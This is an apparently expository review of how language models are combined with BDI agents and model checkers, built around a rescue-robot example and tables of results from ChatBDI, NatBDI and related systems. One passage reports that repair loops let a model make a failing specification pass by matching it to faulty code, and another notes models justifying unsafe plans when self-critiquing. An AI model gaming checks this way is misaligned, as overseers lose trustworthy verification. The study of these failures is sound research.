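The output human(1,1) is both a false alarm and a miss, since it puts a person where there is none and omits the one who is there. The two malformed outputs behave differently because X and Y in the robot's plan are variables. They match any two terms, including words, but cannot match a predicate with only one term. Malformed output is the easiest of the three types to handle, because a filter can reject anything other than the nine permitted predicates. The filter would accept human(1,1), which is one of the nine, and it could not flag the empty output, because many reports mention no location and should produce nothing.

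It might seem harmless to give the searching robot the same beliefs, but a correct translation could then stop it from finding the sister. The robot chooses its next square with this rule:

```
B unchecked(X,Y) :- B square(X,Y) & ~B at(X,Y) & ~B empty(X,Y) & ~B human(X,Y);
```

A square counts as unchecked only if the robot does not believe that a person is in it. If human(2,1) arrives while the robot is somewhere else, (2,1) is removed from the list of squares to visit. The robot searches the other eight and marks them as empty. It then has no plan that applies, because no unchecked squares remain, it cannot conclude that the area is empty, and it is not in the square with the person. So it stops without finding the sister or leaving.

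The property about leaving still holds on this run, because the robot never believes that it may leave. The program was reasonable for its original sensor, which registers a person only in the robot's own square. With a translator, the model checker has to cover all nine predicates wherever the robot is. Checking that the robot eventually leaves would then expose the problem, and a programmer could add a plan for driving to a reported square.

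### What the BDI architecture assumed about sensors

The designers of BDI systems allowed for false beliefs. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, require only that beliefs give information about the "likely state" of the environment. They add in a footnote that an implementation may rely on assumptions, such as accurate sensors, that sometimes fail. Their main example was OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. Its agents received wind measurements from only some aircraft at some places and times, so no single reading could establish the whole wind field.

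An occasional false belief from a language model is therefore nothing new for a BDI agent, since any sensor can produce one. The consequences depend on the agent's plans. But Rao and Georgeff made two simplifications that matter more for speech than for radar. They reduced probabilities to two values, so an agent either believes a statement or does not. To run faster, their practical systems also stored only simple facts, without "or" or "if".

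Suppose the woman had said, "She's in two, one or two, two, I'm not sure." Such a belief store cannot represent her uncertainty. The translator can assert one square, both or neither, and each choice misrepresents what she said. Recent systems still have this limitation. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) notes that robots that use a vision-language model to plan, or to describe the scene to a planner, typically commit to one output instead of tracking several plausible states. A programmer could add a predicate for uncertain reports to the belief store, but would then have to write plans for it and check the program again.

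### Separating perception from planning

The experiments in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) show roughly how much depends on the translator once the planning is sound. They split household tasks into two phases. In the first, a vision-language model explores a simulated home and collects the facts it needs, such as INSIDE(apple, fridge). In the second, a language model plans from those facts while a symbolic model of the household blocks every action whose preconditions do not hold. Every finished plan is therefore executable in the symbolic model, but it is executable in the simulated home only if the symbolic model is sound and the first phase identified the right objects.

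They tested the system with three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, on 200 problems in the simulator VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld. For comparison, the same models controlled the agent directly, choosing one action at a time from the current camera image.

| Model size (parameters) | VirtualHome, two phases | VirtualHome, direct | ALFWorld, two phases | ALFWorld, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 94.5% | 5.5% | 90.3% | 1.5% |
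| 9 billion | 99.5% | 10.0% | 97.8% | 6.0% |
| 27 billion | 99.0% | 62.5% | 95.5% | 26.9% |

The smallest model did much better with two phases than the largest did with direct control. The split alone does not explain this, because the largest model completed only 15.4 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks when it planned from the same collected facts without the symbolic constraints or a search through possible plans. Adding only the constraints raised this to 32.3 per cent, adding only the search raised it to 29.2 per cent, and adding both raised it to 95.5 per cent.

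The remaining failures came mostly from the first phase. Albinhassan and colleagues attribute failures on about 2.3 per cent of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5 per cent of ALFWorld tasks to missing or incorrect facts. The agent had usable facts and still did not reach the goal in only 1 per cent of ALFWorld tasks. In a typical failure, the vision-language model failed to detect a fork that blended into the tabletop, so the planner worked from a description of the room that omitted the fork.

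This system is not a BDI agent, and its tests included no spoken reports or attempts to mislead it. But its symbolic constraints play a similar role to the verified core, because they guarantee something about the plan relative to the facts supplied. As the constraints work better, the translator accounts for a larger share of the remaining failures.

Albinhassan and colleagues also limit how the vision-language model's output is used. It may guide where the agent looks, but a claim that an object is in or on something becomes a fact only after the agent has confirmed it from several viewpoints or by successfully handling the object. The rescue robots could treat speech in the same way. The translator would add reported(2,1) instead of human(2,1), the searching robot would drive there, and only a detection by its own sensor could add human(2,1) and trigger the call for the lifter. A false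 report would then cause a detour for the searching robot instead of sending the lifter to the wrong square. If a report were missing, the robot would search the grid as before and might reach the sister later than it could have.

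## Which systems have been built, and what do their authors claim about verifiability?

Verifiability is a common argument for building BDI agents. Agiollo and Omicini cite it alongside robustness and intelligibility, and report that researchers propose dozens of frameworks a year for adding machine learning to such agents. Luckcuck and colleagues use the word strictly to mean what AJPF can prove about an agent's program, for example that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. Researchers who add language models to agents use "verifiable" and "reliable" more loosely. They may mean that people can read what the agent is doing, that a program checks each step as it happens, or only that the agent could be model checked.

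How much formal verification still guarantees depends on what the language model does. In some systems it only translates messages, while in others it also decides which plans apply or writes the plans.

### A translator for Jason agents

ChatBDI lets people chat with agents written in Jason without changing the agents' source code. A language model translates between people and agents, while Jason's ordinary reasoning cycle still chooses the plans. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025) describe the system in *Let Me Talk to You!* and report detailed error rates, which few papers on such systems do.

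Jason agents exchange messages in KQML format. Each message has a sender, a receiver, content and a speech act, which determines what the receiver does with the content. With `tell`, the receiver adds the content as a belief. With `achieve`, it adopts the content as a goal. `askOne` requests one matching belief, and `tellHow` adds a plan to the receiver's plan library. The wrong speech act can therefore be as bad as the wrong content. If a rescue robot received human(2,1) with `askOne` instead of `tell`, it would look for a matching belief and add nothing.

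An intermediary agent prepares the others by sending them new plans with `tellHow`. These plans let each agent report its plan library and its vocabulary, which consists of its beliefs, the triggers of its plans and the beliefs in their guards. They also let it reply that it has not understood a message. When a person types a sentence, the intermediary then takes these steps:

1. It converts the sentence and every item in the agent's vocabulary into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. It picks the closest item. If even that one is further away than a fixed threshold, the intermediary tells the user that it has not understood, and sends the agent nothing.
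2. It asks the language model to classify the speech act.
3. It gives the language model the chosen item as a template to fill in from the sentence.

Suppose a man called Giacomo tells the agent maria about a bid of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December. If maria has a belief about another bid, the model can use that belief as the template and should produce `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`.

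The threshold is a sensible safeguard, but it is applied before the model fills in any details. If the buried sister is in (2,1) and the model writes human(1,1), the mistake happens in the last step, after the sentence has passed the threshold. The reply for messages that an agent cannot process does not catch the mistake either, because the agent can process human(1,1).

Jason also labels each belief that arrives by message with its sender. A programmer could use this label to write plans that treat reports from people more cautiously than reports from other robots. But ChatBDI sends the translated message as if the person had sent it, so the receiving agent stores a mistranslation as something the person said.

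### How often the translation was right

Gatti and colleagues wrote 229 test sentences for ten domains, including a domestic robot, banking and car control. They measured how often each step gave the right result:

| Step | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right item of vocabulary | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Classifying the speech act | 63.6% | over 90% |
| Producing exactly the right content | 25.2% | 45% |
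| Speech act and content both right | 17.5% | not given |

These results come from small models run on a 2021 laptop with 16 GB of memory. The best model for speech acts had 8 billion parameters, and the best for content had 7 billion. The averages also pool many models and six temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. The figure for finding vocabulary covers 3,435 items, fifteen times the number of sentences, and the one for speech acts covers about 96,000. The 17.5 per cent therefore describes a typical small model, including weak ones, rather than a set-up anyone would choose to deploy. A leading model of late 2026 would very probably do much better, but it is unknown by how much, since *Raise BDI Agents, First Steps* (Gatti, 2026) describes ChatBDI as part of a larger framework for agents in three-dimensional virtual worlds but gives no new error rates.

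In other ways the test was easier than real use. The models already had vocabulary items with the correct predicate name when they produced the content, so the 17.5 per cent excludes mistakes in finding the predicate. Every test sentence had a correct translation, so the results don't show how often the threshold lets through a sentence it should reject, such as a survivor's remark about the cold. The test covered the speech acts `tell`, `askOne` and `askAll`, which requests all matching beliefs, but not `achieve`, which gives an agent a new goal.

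Some of the content errors were trivial, such as wrong capital letters or quotation marks, and Gatti and colleagues expect that ordinary text processing could repair many of these. Others were subtler and harder to spot and fix. When classifying speech acts, the models had most trouble with questions phrased as statements and with requests that contain the word "tell". For example, a survivor who says "I'd like to know if my sister is in two, one" is asking a question. If the model classified it as `tell`, the robot would acquire the belief human(2,1) from someone who didn't know whether it was true.

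Gatti and colleagues claim that ChatBDI makes agents more transparent, but they do not claim to have verified anything. They argue that people can follow the agents' messages in ordinary language and ask how a plan works. The language model also writes those explanations. They ran ChatBDI on two existing Jason programs with only minor technical changes: a household with a beer-fetching robot, and an auction, which a human user won.

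Their strongest claim is that tying the translation to the agent's own vocabulary ensures coherence with its logic and behaviour. This is reasonable for the choice of predicate but hard to reconcile with the results for content. Their own comparison of chat systems also lists "no control guarantee" as a drawback of combining a BDI agent with a language model. In a shorter paper, *ChatBDI* (2025), the same researchers write that translations may be wrong, that fail-safe mechanisms are necessary, and that older chatbot tools such as Rasa and Dialogflow may be preferable where security matters, though those tools need training data for each domain. Gatti and colleagues accept that a Jason system built on Dialogflow is more reliable for specialised jobs like allocating hospital beds, and that ChatBDI gives up some control for generality.

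They also warn that adding plans to a running agent may be a security risk. Adding plans also affects verification, since a model checker's result holds only for the plan library it explored. The plans ChatBDI adds only answer requests, so they are probably harmless, but someone would have to repeat the check with them included. The planned next version would be much harder to verify, because it would let users teach an agent new plans in ordinary language.

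### Narrower translators

Laurent Frering, Gerald Steinbauer-Wagner and Andreas Holzinger published the system closest to ChatBDI in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, as a step towards reliable human–robot interaction. According to Gatti and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o interprets a person's instruction and a Jason agent provides the "verifiable reasoning". The translation covers only one command, goto(X,Y), and uses a prompt written specifically for this system. No code is available.

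Gatti and colleagues count the single command as a limitation, but it would make model checking easier. A map with nine squares allows only nine commands, so a checker could try them all in every situation. ChatBDI's auction is harder to check because a bid can contain any price, and someone would first have to reduce the prices to a finite set. Checking the nine commands would show that the robot responds properly to whichever one it receives, but not that the command it receives is the one the person gave.

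Banihashemi, Lespérance and Liaskos (2026), in *Toward a Requirements-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Developing Trustworthy AI Agent Systems*, also confine the language model to translation. Their example is a meeting scheduler written in IndiGolog, a logic-based agent language that is not a BDI language but has a similar purpose. An analyst first diagrams everyone's goals and the permitted ways to achieve them, and a set of rules translates the diagram into the program. The language model reads participants' emails and lists the times when each person is available, would prefer to meet, or could meet if necessary. The symbolic program decides whom to contact and in what order, and another symbolic component, such as a constraint solver, picks the time.

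The program treats the model's answer as an external event whose effects the programmer has defined. For example, if Tuesday is on the list of available times, the program records that the person is available on Tuesday. The work is divided between model and program in the same way as in the rescue example.

The IndiGolog interpreter can search for a run that violates a safety property. Banihashemi and colleagues suggest checking that the system never tries to choose a time before it has collected constraints from all important participants. They say model checking is also possible because the whole system has a formal specification. They do not report running either kind of check or testing the language model.

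In their published code, the last test before choosing a time carries the comment "wait until all have responded". Read literally, the test lets the program continue when a participant's reply has arrived but the language model has not yet extracted anything from it. An earlier loop may rule this case out, and a systematic search would show whether it does.

Even a successful search would not rule out the model misreading an email. If someone's email offers Tuesday and the model returns three empty lists, the program still records that it has extracted that person's constraints. The safety property holds, but the meeting may take place without an important participant. Banihashemi and colleagues list as open questions how accurate language models are and whether users should check the models' interpretations.

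### When the model also checks the guards

*BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) presents NatBDI, an earlier system that has no translator because its beliefs are ordinary sentences. NatBDI is meant to let developers who are not experts in an agent programming language instruct an agent in ordinary language. They write plans in a fixed pattern of goal, conditions and steps, but word each part freely. For example, one plan for getting a metal pot applies if the agent is in the kitchen and sees a closed cupboard.

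To test these conditions, NatBDI uses a language model trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. If B is the set of beliefs and C the set of conditions in a guard, the guard holds when

∀c ∈ C ∃b ∈ B : nli(b, c)

That is, every condition c must follow, according to the model, from at least one belief b. For example, the belief "this room is called the kitchen" should satisfy the condition "you are in the kitchen". Such models normally distinguish a sentence that contradicts another from one that has no bearing on it. NatBDI treats both as "does not follow", which is the closed-world assumption again.

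The formula compares beliefs one at a time, so NatBDI can miss conclusions that depend on combining two beliefs. Suppose a rescue agent believes "My sister is in the kitchen" and "The kitchen is square two, one". A plan with the condition "someone is in square two, one" would not apply, because neither belief is enough alone. In GWENDOLEN, a programmer could write a one-line rule to combine them.

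Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. In one task the agent had to find a non-living object and put it in a container, and in the other it had to melt a substance. When no plan applied, the agent used a policy learned by trial and error. That policy alone scored 0.66 out of 1 for finding and 0.03 for melting. Much of the 0.66 was easy to earn, since just picking up a non-living object earns half the points. With 30 plans for finding and 13 for melting, the scores rose to 0.98 and 0.67.

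The more revealing experiment kept the plans the same and changed only the model that checked the guards:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on an inference benchmark | Finding | Melting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 22 million | 82.2% | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 110 million | 84.6% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 90.8% | 0.98 | 0.67 |

An improvement of less than nine percentage points in accuracy almost tripled the melting score. That score is imprecise because it comes from only nine versions of the task, but it is plausible that a small gain in accuracy has a large effect. Melting something requires a chain of subgoals, and one wrong judgement about a guard can make the agent choose an irrelevant plan or give up before it reaches the rest. All three models are very small by current standards, and a current model would make fewer such mistakes.

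Ichida and colleagues say that people can scrutinise the agent's beliefs and control it through its plans. Both claims are true up to a point. A person can read the sentence the agent believes and the condition on the plan, but can't see why the model inferred one from the other.

This design is also much harder to verify than a translator. In GWENDOLEN, the model checker can work out whether a guard holds. For NatBDI, it would have to run the neural network on every pair of sentences, and there are infinitely many possible sentences. It could instead treat each judgement as random, as AJPF treats sensor readings, but then any plan for the current goal could start at any moment, and few properties worth proving would hold.

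A project brief from the University of Manchester, *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026), proposes rebuilding NatBDI in an existing framework, such as Jason or GWENDOLEN. It presents as an open question whether language models can provide an alternative to plans written by programmers. Using GWENDOLEN would make it more feasible to verify the system with AJPF, but none of the project's four milestones involves verification.

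### When the model writes the plans

In ChatBDI and NatBDI, people still write the plans. Gatti and colleagues mention a Jason system in which a language model generates them instead. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes a question-answering agent in which a language model extracts beliefs from the question, formulates the goal, selects or writes a plan, and carries out each step with tools such as web search. Conventional code stores the beliefs, runs the steps in the right order and checks the result of each one.

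Lawton and colleagues, at the University of Utah, illustrate this with the question of how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run from the Earth to the Moon at his record pace. The model's plan is to look up his pace and the distance, divide one by the other, and round the result. For each step, the model also writes a condition that should hold afterwards. For instance, after looking up the pace, the agent should have a belief called `denominator`.

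In the paper, "verification" means checking these conditions while the agent runs. About 90 per cent of them require only that a belief with a certain name exists, which a simple pattern match can test. For other conditions, the language model writes a short program in the logic language Prolog, which an interpreter evaluates. If neither method works, a language model judges whether the condition holds.

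Lawton and colleagues point out that a model cannot hallucinate the result of the pattern match, but it can still hallucinate the belief being matched. In one run, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace. The condition that `denominator` exists was still true, because it does not test the value, and the agent eventually answered 0.00036 hours when the right answer was 17 thousand.

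The check concerns only the agent's beliefs, like the formulas for the rescue robots, and it covers only the current run, unlike AJPF. It is still useful for catching a step that produced nothing or stored its result under the wrong name.

The more demanding checks had little effect. The agent rarely used Prolog, and when it did, the model often wrote programs the interpreter could not evaluate. Using a language model as the judge is the weakest option because, as Dantas and colleagues note, a model that generates unsafe plans can also justify them when asked to criticise its own work.

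Lawton and colleagues tested the agent on 53 questions from the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the agent answered five correctly (9.4 per cent) in a single pass. Starting with 52 plans from an earlier run did not change the score, but it improved some of the reasoning. On the Kipchoge question, the agent now reached 16.95 and was marked wrong only because it did not round. The best result was seven correct answers (13.2 per cent), in a run that allowed three attempts per question and revised the plans after wrong answers. For comparison, Lawton and colleagues cite about 30 per cent for early GPT-4 agents and about 95 per cent for people.

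They blame the low scores mainly on poor web searches and on the agent's tendency to search the web for data that was in a local file. They conclude that the scores do not measure the value of the BDI design. That is fair, but they did not report how Qwen3-8B performs on the same questions without the BDI loop, so the results don't show whether the loop helped.

In *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, Robol and Giorgini (2026) use a language model to evolve BDI agents, and report limits in stability and in how well behaviour carries over. Because the system rewrites its own agents, a proof about one version would be of little use unless the next version preserved the proven behaviour.

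*BDI Agent-Based Access Control Reasoning for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposes the opposite arrangement, in which Jason agents control access to the documents that a language model can draw on. This looks like a better candidate for a strict proof, because a model checker would not need to assume anything about the language model's reliability as long as the language model's output plays no part in access decisions.

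### Where researchers do use model checkers

Outside BDI programming, researchers run model checkers on what language models produce. Dantas and colleagues describe work that translates plans from ordinary language into a formal model and checks them against rules in temporal logic, and other work that checks how a language model has divided tasks among several robots. In a study with twelve participants, model checking improved the plans that people made. None of the 38 studies in their review showed model checking working on realistic long tasks, where a plan may have hundreds of actions. These checks also examine one plan at a time, whereas AJPF examines the program that chooses among plans, including what it does when a plan fails.

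Another approach checks a statistical model of the agent. AgentGuard, which Dantas and colleagues also describe, observes a running agent, estimates how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and runs a probabilistic model checker on the resulting model. This works for any agent, even one with no readable program. But the results are only as accurate as the estimates, which may omit behaviour that has not yet occurred.

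A BDI agent whose language model only translates could in principle be strictly checked, with random predicates replacing the translator as they did the satellite's sensors. The table compares the hybrid systems on this point and on what their authors offer instead.

| System | What the language model supplies | What stays symbolic | What the researchers tested | What "verifiable" or "reliable" amounts to | Model checker run on the hybrid? |
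|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBDI | Speech act and content of messages | Plans, guards and choice of plan | Translation of 229 sentences; two demonstrations | People can read messages and plans; no claim of proof | None reported |
| Frering and colleagues' robot | The command goto(X,Y) | Reasoning in Jason | Interpretation of commands with GPT-4o | A BDI agent does the reasoning | None mentioned by Gatti and colleagues |
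| IndiGolog meeting scheduler | Times extracted from emails | Order of tasks and choice of time | No test results; a worked example only | The formal specification makes a check possible | None reported |
| NatBDI | Judgements on whether guards hold | Reasoning cycle and hand-written plans | Two ScienceWorld tasks | People can read beliefs and plans | None reported |
| Utah agent | Beliefs, goals, plans and the execution of steps | Belief store, order of steps and simple checks | 53 GAIA questions | A program checks each step during the run | None reported |

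## Should the language model work before deployment or while the agent runs?

When an agent calls a language model while running, as in ChatBDI and NatBDI, the model's output takes effect as a belief, a plan or a decision before anyone has looked at it. The model can instead write plans, a predicate vocabulary or properties at design time. People and tools then check what it wrote, and the developers freeze the result, so the running agent needs no language model for that job. Most BDI systems already use plans that programmers fixed in advance, as Agiollo and Omicini note, so design-time use changes little except who drafts the plan library.

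The same jobs can go in either place, but the evidence differs:

| Job | Before deployment | While the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing plans | A model checker can explore the agent with its finished plan library | Each new plan changes the program, so the earlier proof no longer covers it |
| Writing properties | People can compare each formula with the requirement before relying on a proof | A tool can check the formula at once, but nobody has time to confirm that it means the right thing |
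| Translating reports | The model writes fixed translation rules, which people can read and test | A proof can cover the agent's response to every permitted predicate; only tests show how often the predicate is right |
| Choosing among plans | The model writes guards or a ranking, which the check then includes | A proof can cover every choice the model might make; only tests show whether it chooses well |

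A model checker can explore a program regardless of who wrote it. If a language model drafted the lifting robot's plans before deployment, AJPF could explore them just as it would hand-written plans, and the result would hold until someone changed the plans. To get an equivalent result for a live translator, someone would have to work out the model's answer to every sentence a survivor might say, and there is no finite list of those sentences. A test on a few hundred recorded reports is evidence about similar reports, but it can't rule out a mistake on the next one.

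Some proofs remain valid when a language model makes choices while the agent runs. If a model chose among the searching robot's applicable plans, the property about leaving would still hold, because every plan that lets the robot leave has the right trigger or guard. But the property about visiting every square could fail if the library contained another applicable plan and the model kept choosing it.

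### What each placement costs

A frozen plan library has no response to events that its designers didn't foresee. If a survivor smells gas and no plan mentions gas, the lifting robot keeps lifting. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, propose a solution for GWENDOLEN agents, using a Mars rover as their example. If one of the rover's movements keeps failing, a planner looks for a replacement, or a learning component works out a new description of what the action does. AJPF can then check the patched plan before the rover uses it. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011) takes a similar approach and uses the counterexample from a failed check to guide the repair.

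Stringer and colleagues assume that changing a plan normally means verifying the agent again. They suggest that replacing an action with one that does the same job might not require this, but leave the question of when to later research. Where learning from failure is dangerous, as with drones, they think a controlled stop would be safest.

Checking again also takes time. The check of the satellite with failing thrusters took over an hour, and a damaged satellite may not have that long. If the check has already covered every possible output of a live translator, the only delay is the time the model needs to answer.

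The rescue robots' developers write the plans and properties before deployment, so there is time to review them. The translator has to handle survivors' speech as it arrives, and nobody knows in advance what they will say. Fixed rules could recognise "two, one" but would miss "the room behind the kitchen". The translator therefore has the best case for a live model.

### One model writes the plan's model and the property

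A language model can still make mistakes when it is used at design time. A proof is only as useful as the property it proves, and a language model may have written that property as well.

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues tested such an arrangement on a simplified task from PlanBench, a planning benchmark. The system was given a plan and a description of its setting in ordinary language, and had to decide whether the plan was valid. The language model saw one worked example and then wrote an input file for NuSMV, an established model checker. Each fact became a true-or-false variable, and each action became a rule that changed the variables if its preconditions held. A variable called `stage` stepped through the plan's actions in order. The language model also wrote the property to check, F(goal), which means that the goal eventually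 holds (F is another way of writing ◇). For comparison, Ramani and colleagues asked the same models directly whether each plan was valid.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 score | No usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with model checker | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 96.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 asked directly | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with model checker | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 51.5% | 34.6% |
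| GPT-4o asked directly | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% | 0% |

Precision is the share of accepted plans that were valid, recall is the share of valid plans that the system accepted, and the F1 score combines the two. With the model checker, GPT-5 erred mostly by rejecting valid plans. It rejected about one valid plan in 15, while only about one accepted plan in 180 was invalid. These scores leave out the cases where NuSMV could not process the file. Counting those as wrong would reduce GPT-5's accuracy from 95.9 to about 89 per cent. Asking GPT-5 directly gave better answers in a third of the time.

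Some of GPT-5's files passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do, which is more worrying than the errors in the table. Ramani and colleagues don't say how many, and readers can't work it out from the F1 score, which only compares the final verdict with the right one. Dantas and colleagues also point out that nobody established that the generated models had the right meaning.

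Asking GPT-5 directly would have worked better for someone who only wanted to know whether a plan was valid. Ramani and colleagues still favour the formal route because a direct answer carries no formal guarantee. However, the guarantee covers the generated file, and it extends to the plan only if the file describes the plan correctly. The file's main advantage is that a person can read it and find the mistake.

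### When both contain the same mistake

Suppose the rescue team requires that the lifter must not lift rubble from a square until the searching robot has confirmed that a person is there. The vocabulary contains reported(X,Y) for what survivors say and human(X,Y) for what the searching robot's sensor detects. A language model takes a survivor's report to be confirmation enough, and writes this plan:

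```
+!free(human) : { B reported(X,Y), B at(X,Y), ~B clear } <- lift(rubble);
```

It then writes a property for each square, such as

□((A lift(rubble) ∧ B at(2,1)) ⇒ B reported(2,1))

The check passes, although the robot lifts rubble in response to any report that names a square, even if no sensor has confirmed it. The model checker finds no counterexample because the robot's program and the property contain the same mistake. If the property had required human(2,1), the checker would have found a run in which the robot lifts after an unconfirmed report. If only the property had been wrong, the checker would have found a run in which the sensor detects someone whom nobody had reported.

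*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this, using C programs instead of agent plans. The researchers gave three language models a requirement in ordinary language and a program that might be wrong. The models wrote formal specifications, and a verification tool tried to prove that each program met its specification. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong, so the proof should have failed for those if the specification was faithful. GPT-5.5 wrote 33 specifications that wrong programs were proved to meet. By the researchers' automated classification, 27 of them followed the program's error and six were too weak to expose it. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini wrote 83, of which 48 followed the error.

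A pass is still evidence that a program is correct, but its strength depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.5's specifications passed on 25.2 per cent of correct programs and 3.7 per cent of wrong ones, a ratio of about seven to one. For GPT-5.4-mini the figures were 14.6 and 9.2 per cent, so a pass was only weak evidence. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode, which probably made the results worse. But people had written these programs, and a model that writes a specification for its own program might well repeat its own misreading more often than these models followed other people's errors.

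Sending a failed specification back for repair can make this worse, because the model can make it pass by changing it to match the faulty program. When Wang and colleagues added a repair loop, the number of faithful specifications GPT-5.5 produced for wrong programs fell slightly, from 256 to 251, although the other two models improved.

Using a different language model for the property helps only partly, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on two leaderboards and found that, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one and 60 per cent on the other. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

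In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used a million inputs to test 48 programs that coding agents had written from the same specification. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

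A person who writes the property may also misread an ambiguous requirement. The 27 human programmers in the 1986 experiment that Ron and colleagues repeated made correlated errors too. Clearer requirements therefore help whoever writes the property. The rescue team could have avoided the mistake above by defining "confirmed".

A missing property is harder to notice than a wrong one, because no check fails. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), a language model wrote 72 formal queries, of which 69 compiled without errors, but it captured only 43 of the 71 requirements in the reference set. It often left out conditions such as guaranteed task completion and failure detection. Translations can also get connecting words wrong. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports one that reduced an "unless"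 clause to a simple negation, although the clause meant "until a condition occurs".

### Plans from temporal logic

*Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) presents ATLantis, a tool that generates AgentSpeak plans before deployment without using a language model. ATL is a temporal logic for describing what groups of agents can achieve. For example, ⟨⟨searcher, lifter⟩⟩F freed means that the searcher and lifter robots have a strategy for eventually freeing the person, whatever any other agent does.

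ATLantis requires a developer to describe the world formally instead of prompting a language model. The description covers the world's variables, the agents' actions, and how each combination of actions changes the variables. The developer also writes the goal in ATL. For every state of knowledge the agent might be in, ATLantis uses an existing model checker, MCMAS, to look for a strategy. It writes each strategy as a plan, with the state of knowledge as its guard. Doing this in advance avoids the delay of solving the problem again after every observation.

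Léveillé tried the tool on a game in which two agents must meet at a treasure on a grid of four rows and three columns. The tool generated 11,025 plans for one agent in just under five minutes. An agent may have narrowed a row down to any of the 15 non-empty sets of four values, and a column to any of the seven non-empty sets of three. Each of the two agents has a row and a column, so the total is 15 × 7 × 15 × 7 = 11,025. By the same count, a third agent would bring the total to more than a million.

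The description must be correct and the world deterministic, so the tool cannot handle rubble that shifts unpredictably. Léveillé also warns that small mistakes in the description can lead to plans that violate the intended behaviour. The tool can represent uncertainty for only one agent and assumes that all other agents know everything.

A generated plan is also not guaranteed to work in every situation that its guard allows, because the method counts a goal as achievable if a strategy exists for each of the situations that the agent can't tell apart, even if those strategies differ. The agent makes up for this by dropping its plan and selecting a new one whenever its beliefs change.

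The goal formula can still misstate the requirement, and every plan would then pursue the wrong goal. But people only have to check one description and a few formulas, instead of a new translation for each plan. Having a language model write the formulas would bring back some of the risk. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, found that the best system they tested got the meaning right 86 per cent of the time. Some sentences have no single right translation. For example, "Every agent can prevent a breach" may mean that each agent can prevent some breach or that there is one breach that they can all prevent.

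### What an update does to earlier evidence

If developers replace a language model that they used only at design time, the existing plans and the proof about them don't change. Developers need a new check only if they use the new model to rewrite something. If the model instead translates inputs into predicates while the agent runs, the proof about how the agent responds to each predicate still holds because it never depended on the model, but the measured error rates no longer apply because they describe the old model.

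A better model will not necessarily improve on those rates, because it can get cases wrong that the old model got right. Sheng and Lu (2026) studied these "negative flips" in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Average accuracy rose with every update they studied. Yet on one coding benchmark, in each of five updates, the new model got between 17 and 40 problems wrong out of the 121 to 296 that the old model had got right. These were small models with their reasoning modes off, so the rates may not carry over to leading models.

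Staying with the old version also has drawbacks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge search results. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7 per cent of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right, while Llama 3 got wrong 21.8 per cent of those that Llama 3.1 got right.

A model that runs on its provider's servers can also change without a new version number. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In their small trial, a database function from the same model passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect the model had changed silently, but identical prompts also gave varying results in the trial, so the failure may have been chance.

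Chishti and colleagues recommend setting limits for each kind of risk and blocking any update that exceeds one. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change. For the rescue robots, the tests could be recorded survivor reports, with separate limits for wrong squares and missed people, so that an improvement in one couldn't hide a decline in the other. But a team that uses a hosted model may not know when to rerun the tests, because the model may be updated without notice. Storing a model with downloadable weights on the robot would avoid this problem and keep the translator working if the earthquake had cut off the network.

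## Can generated plans be checked before they enter the plan library?

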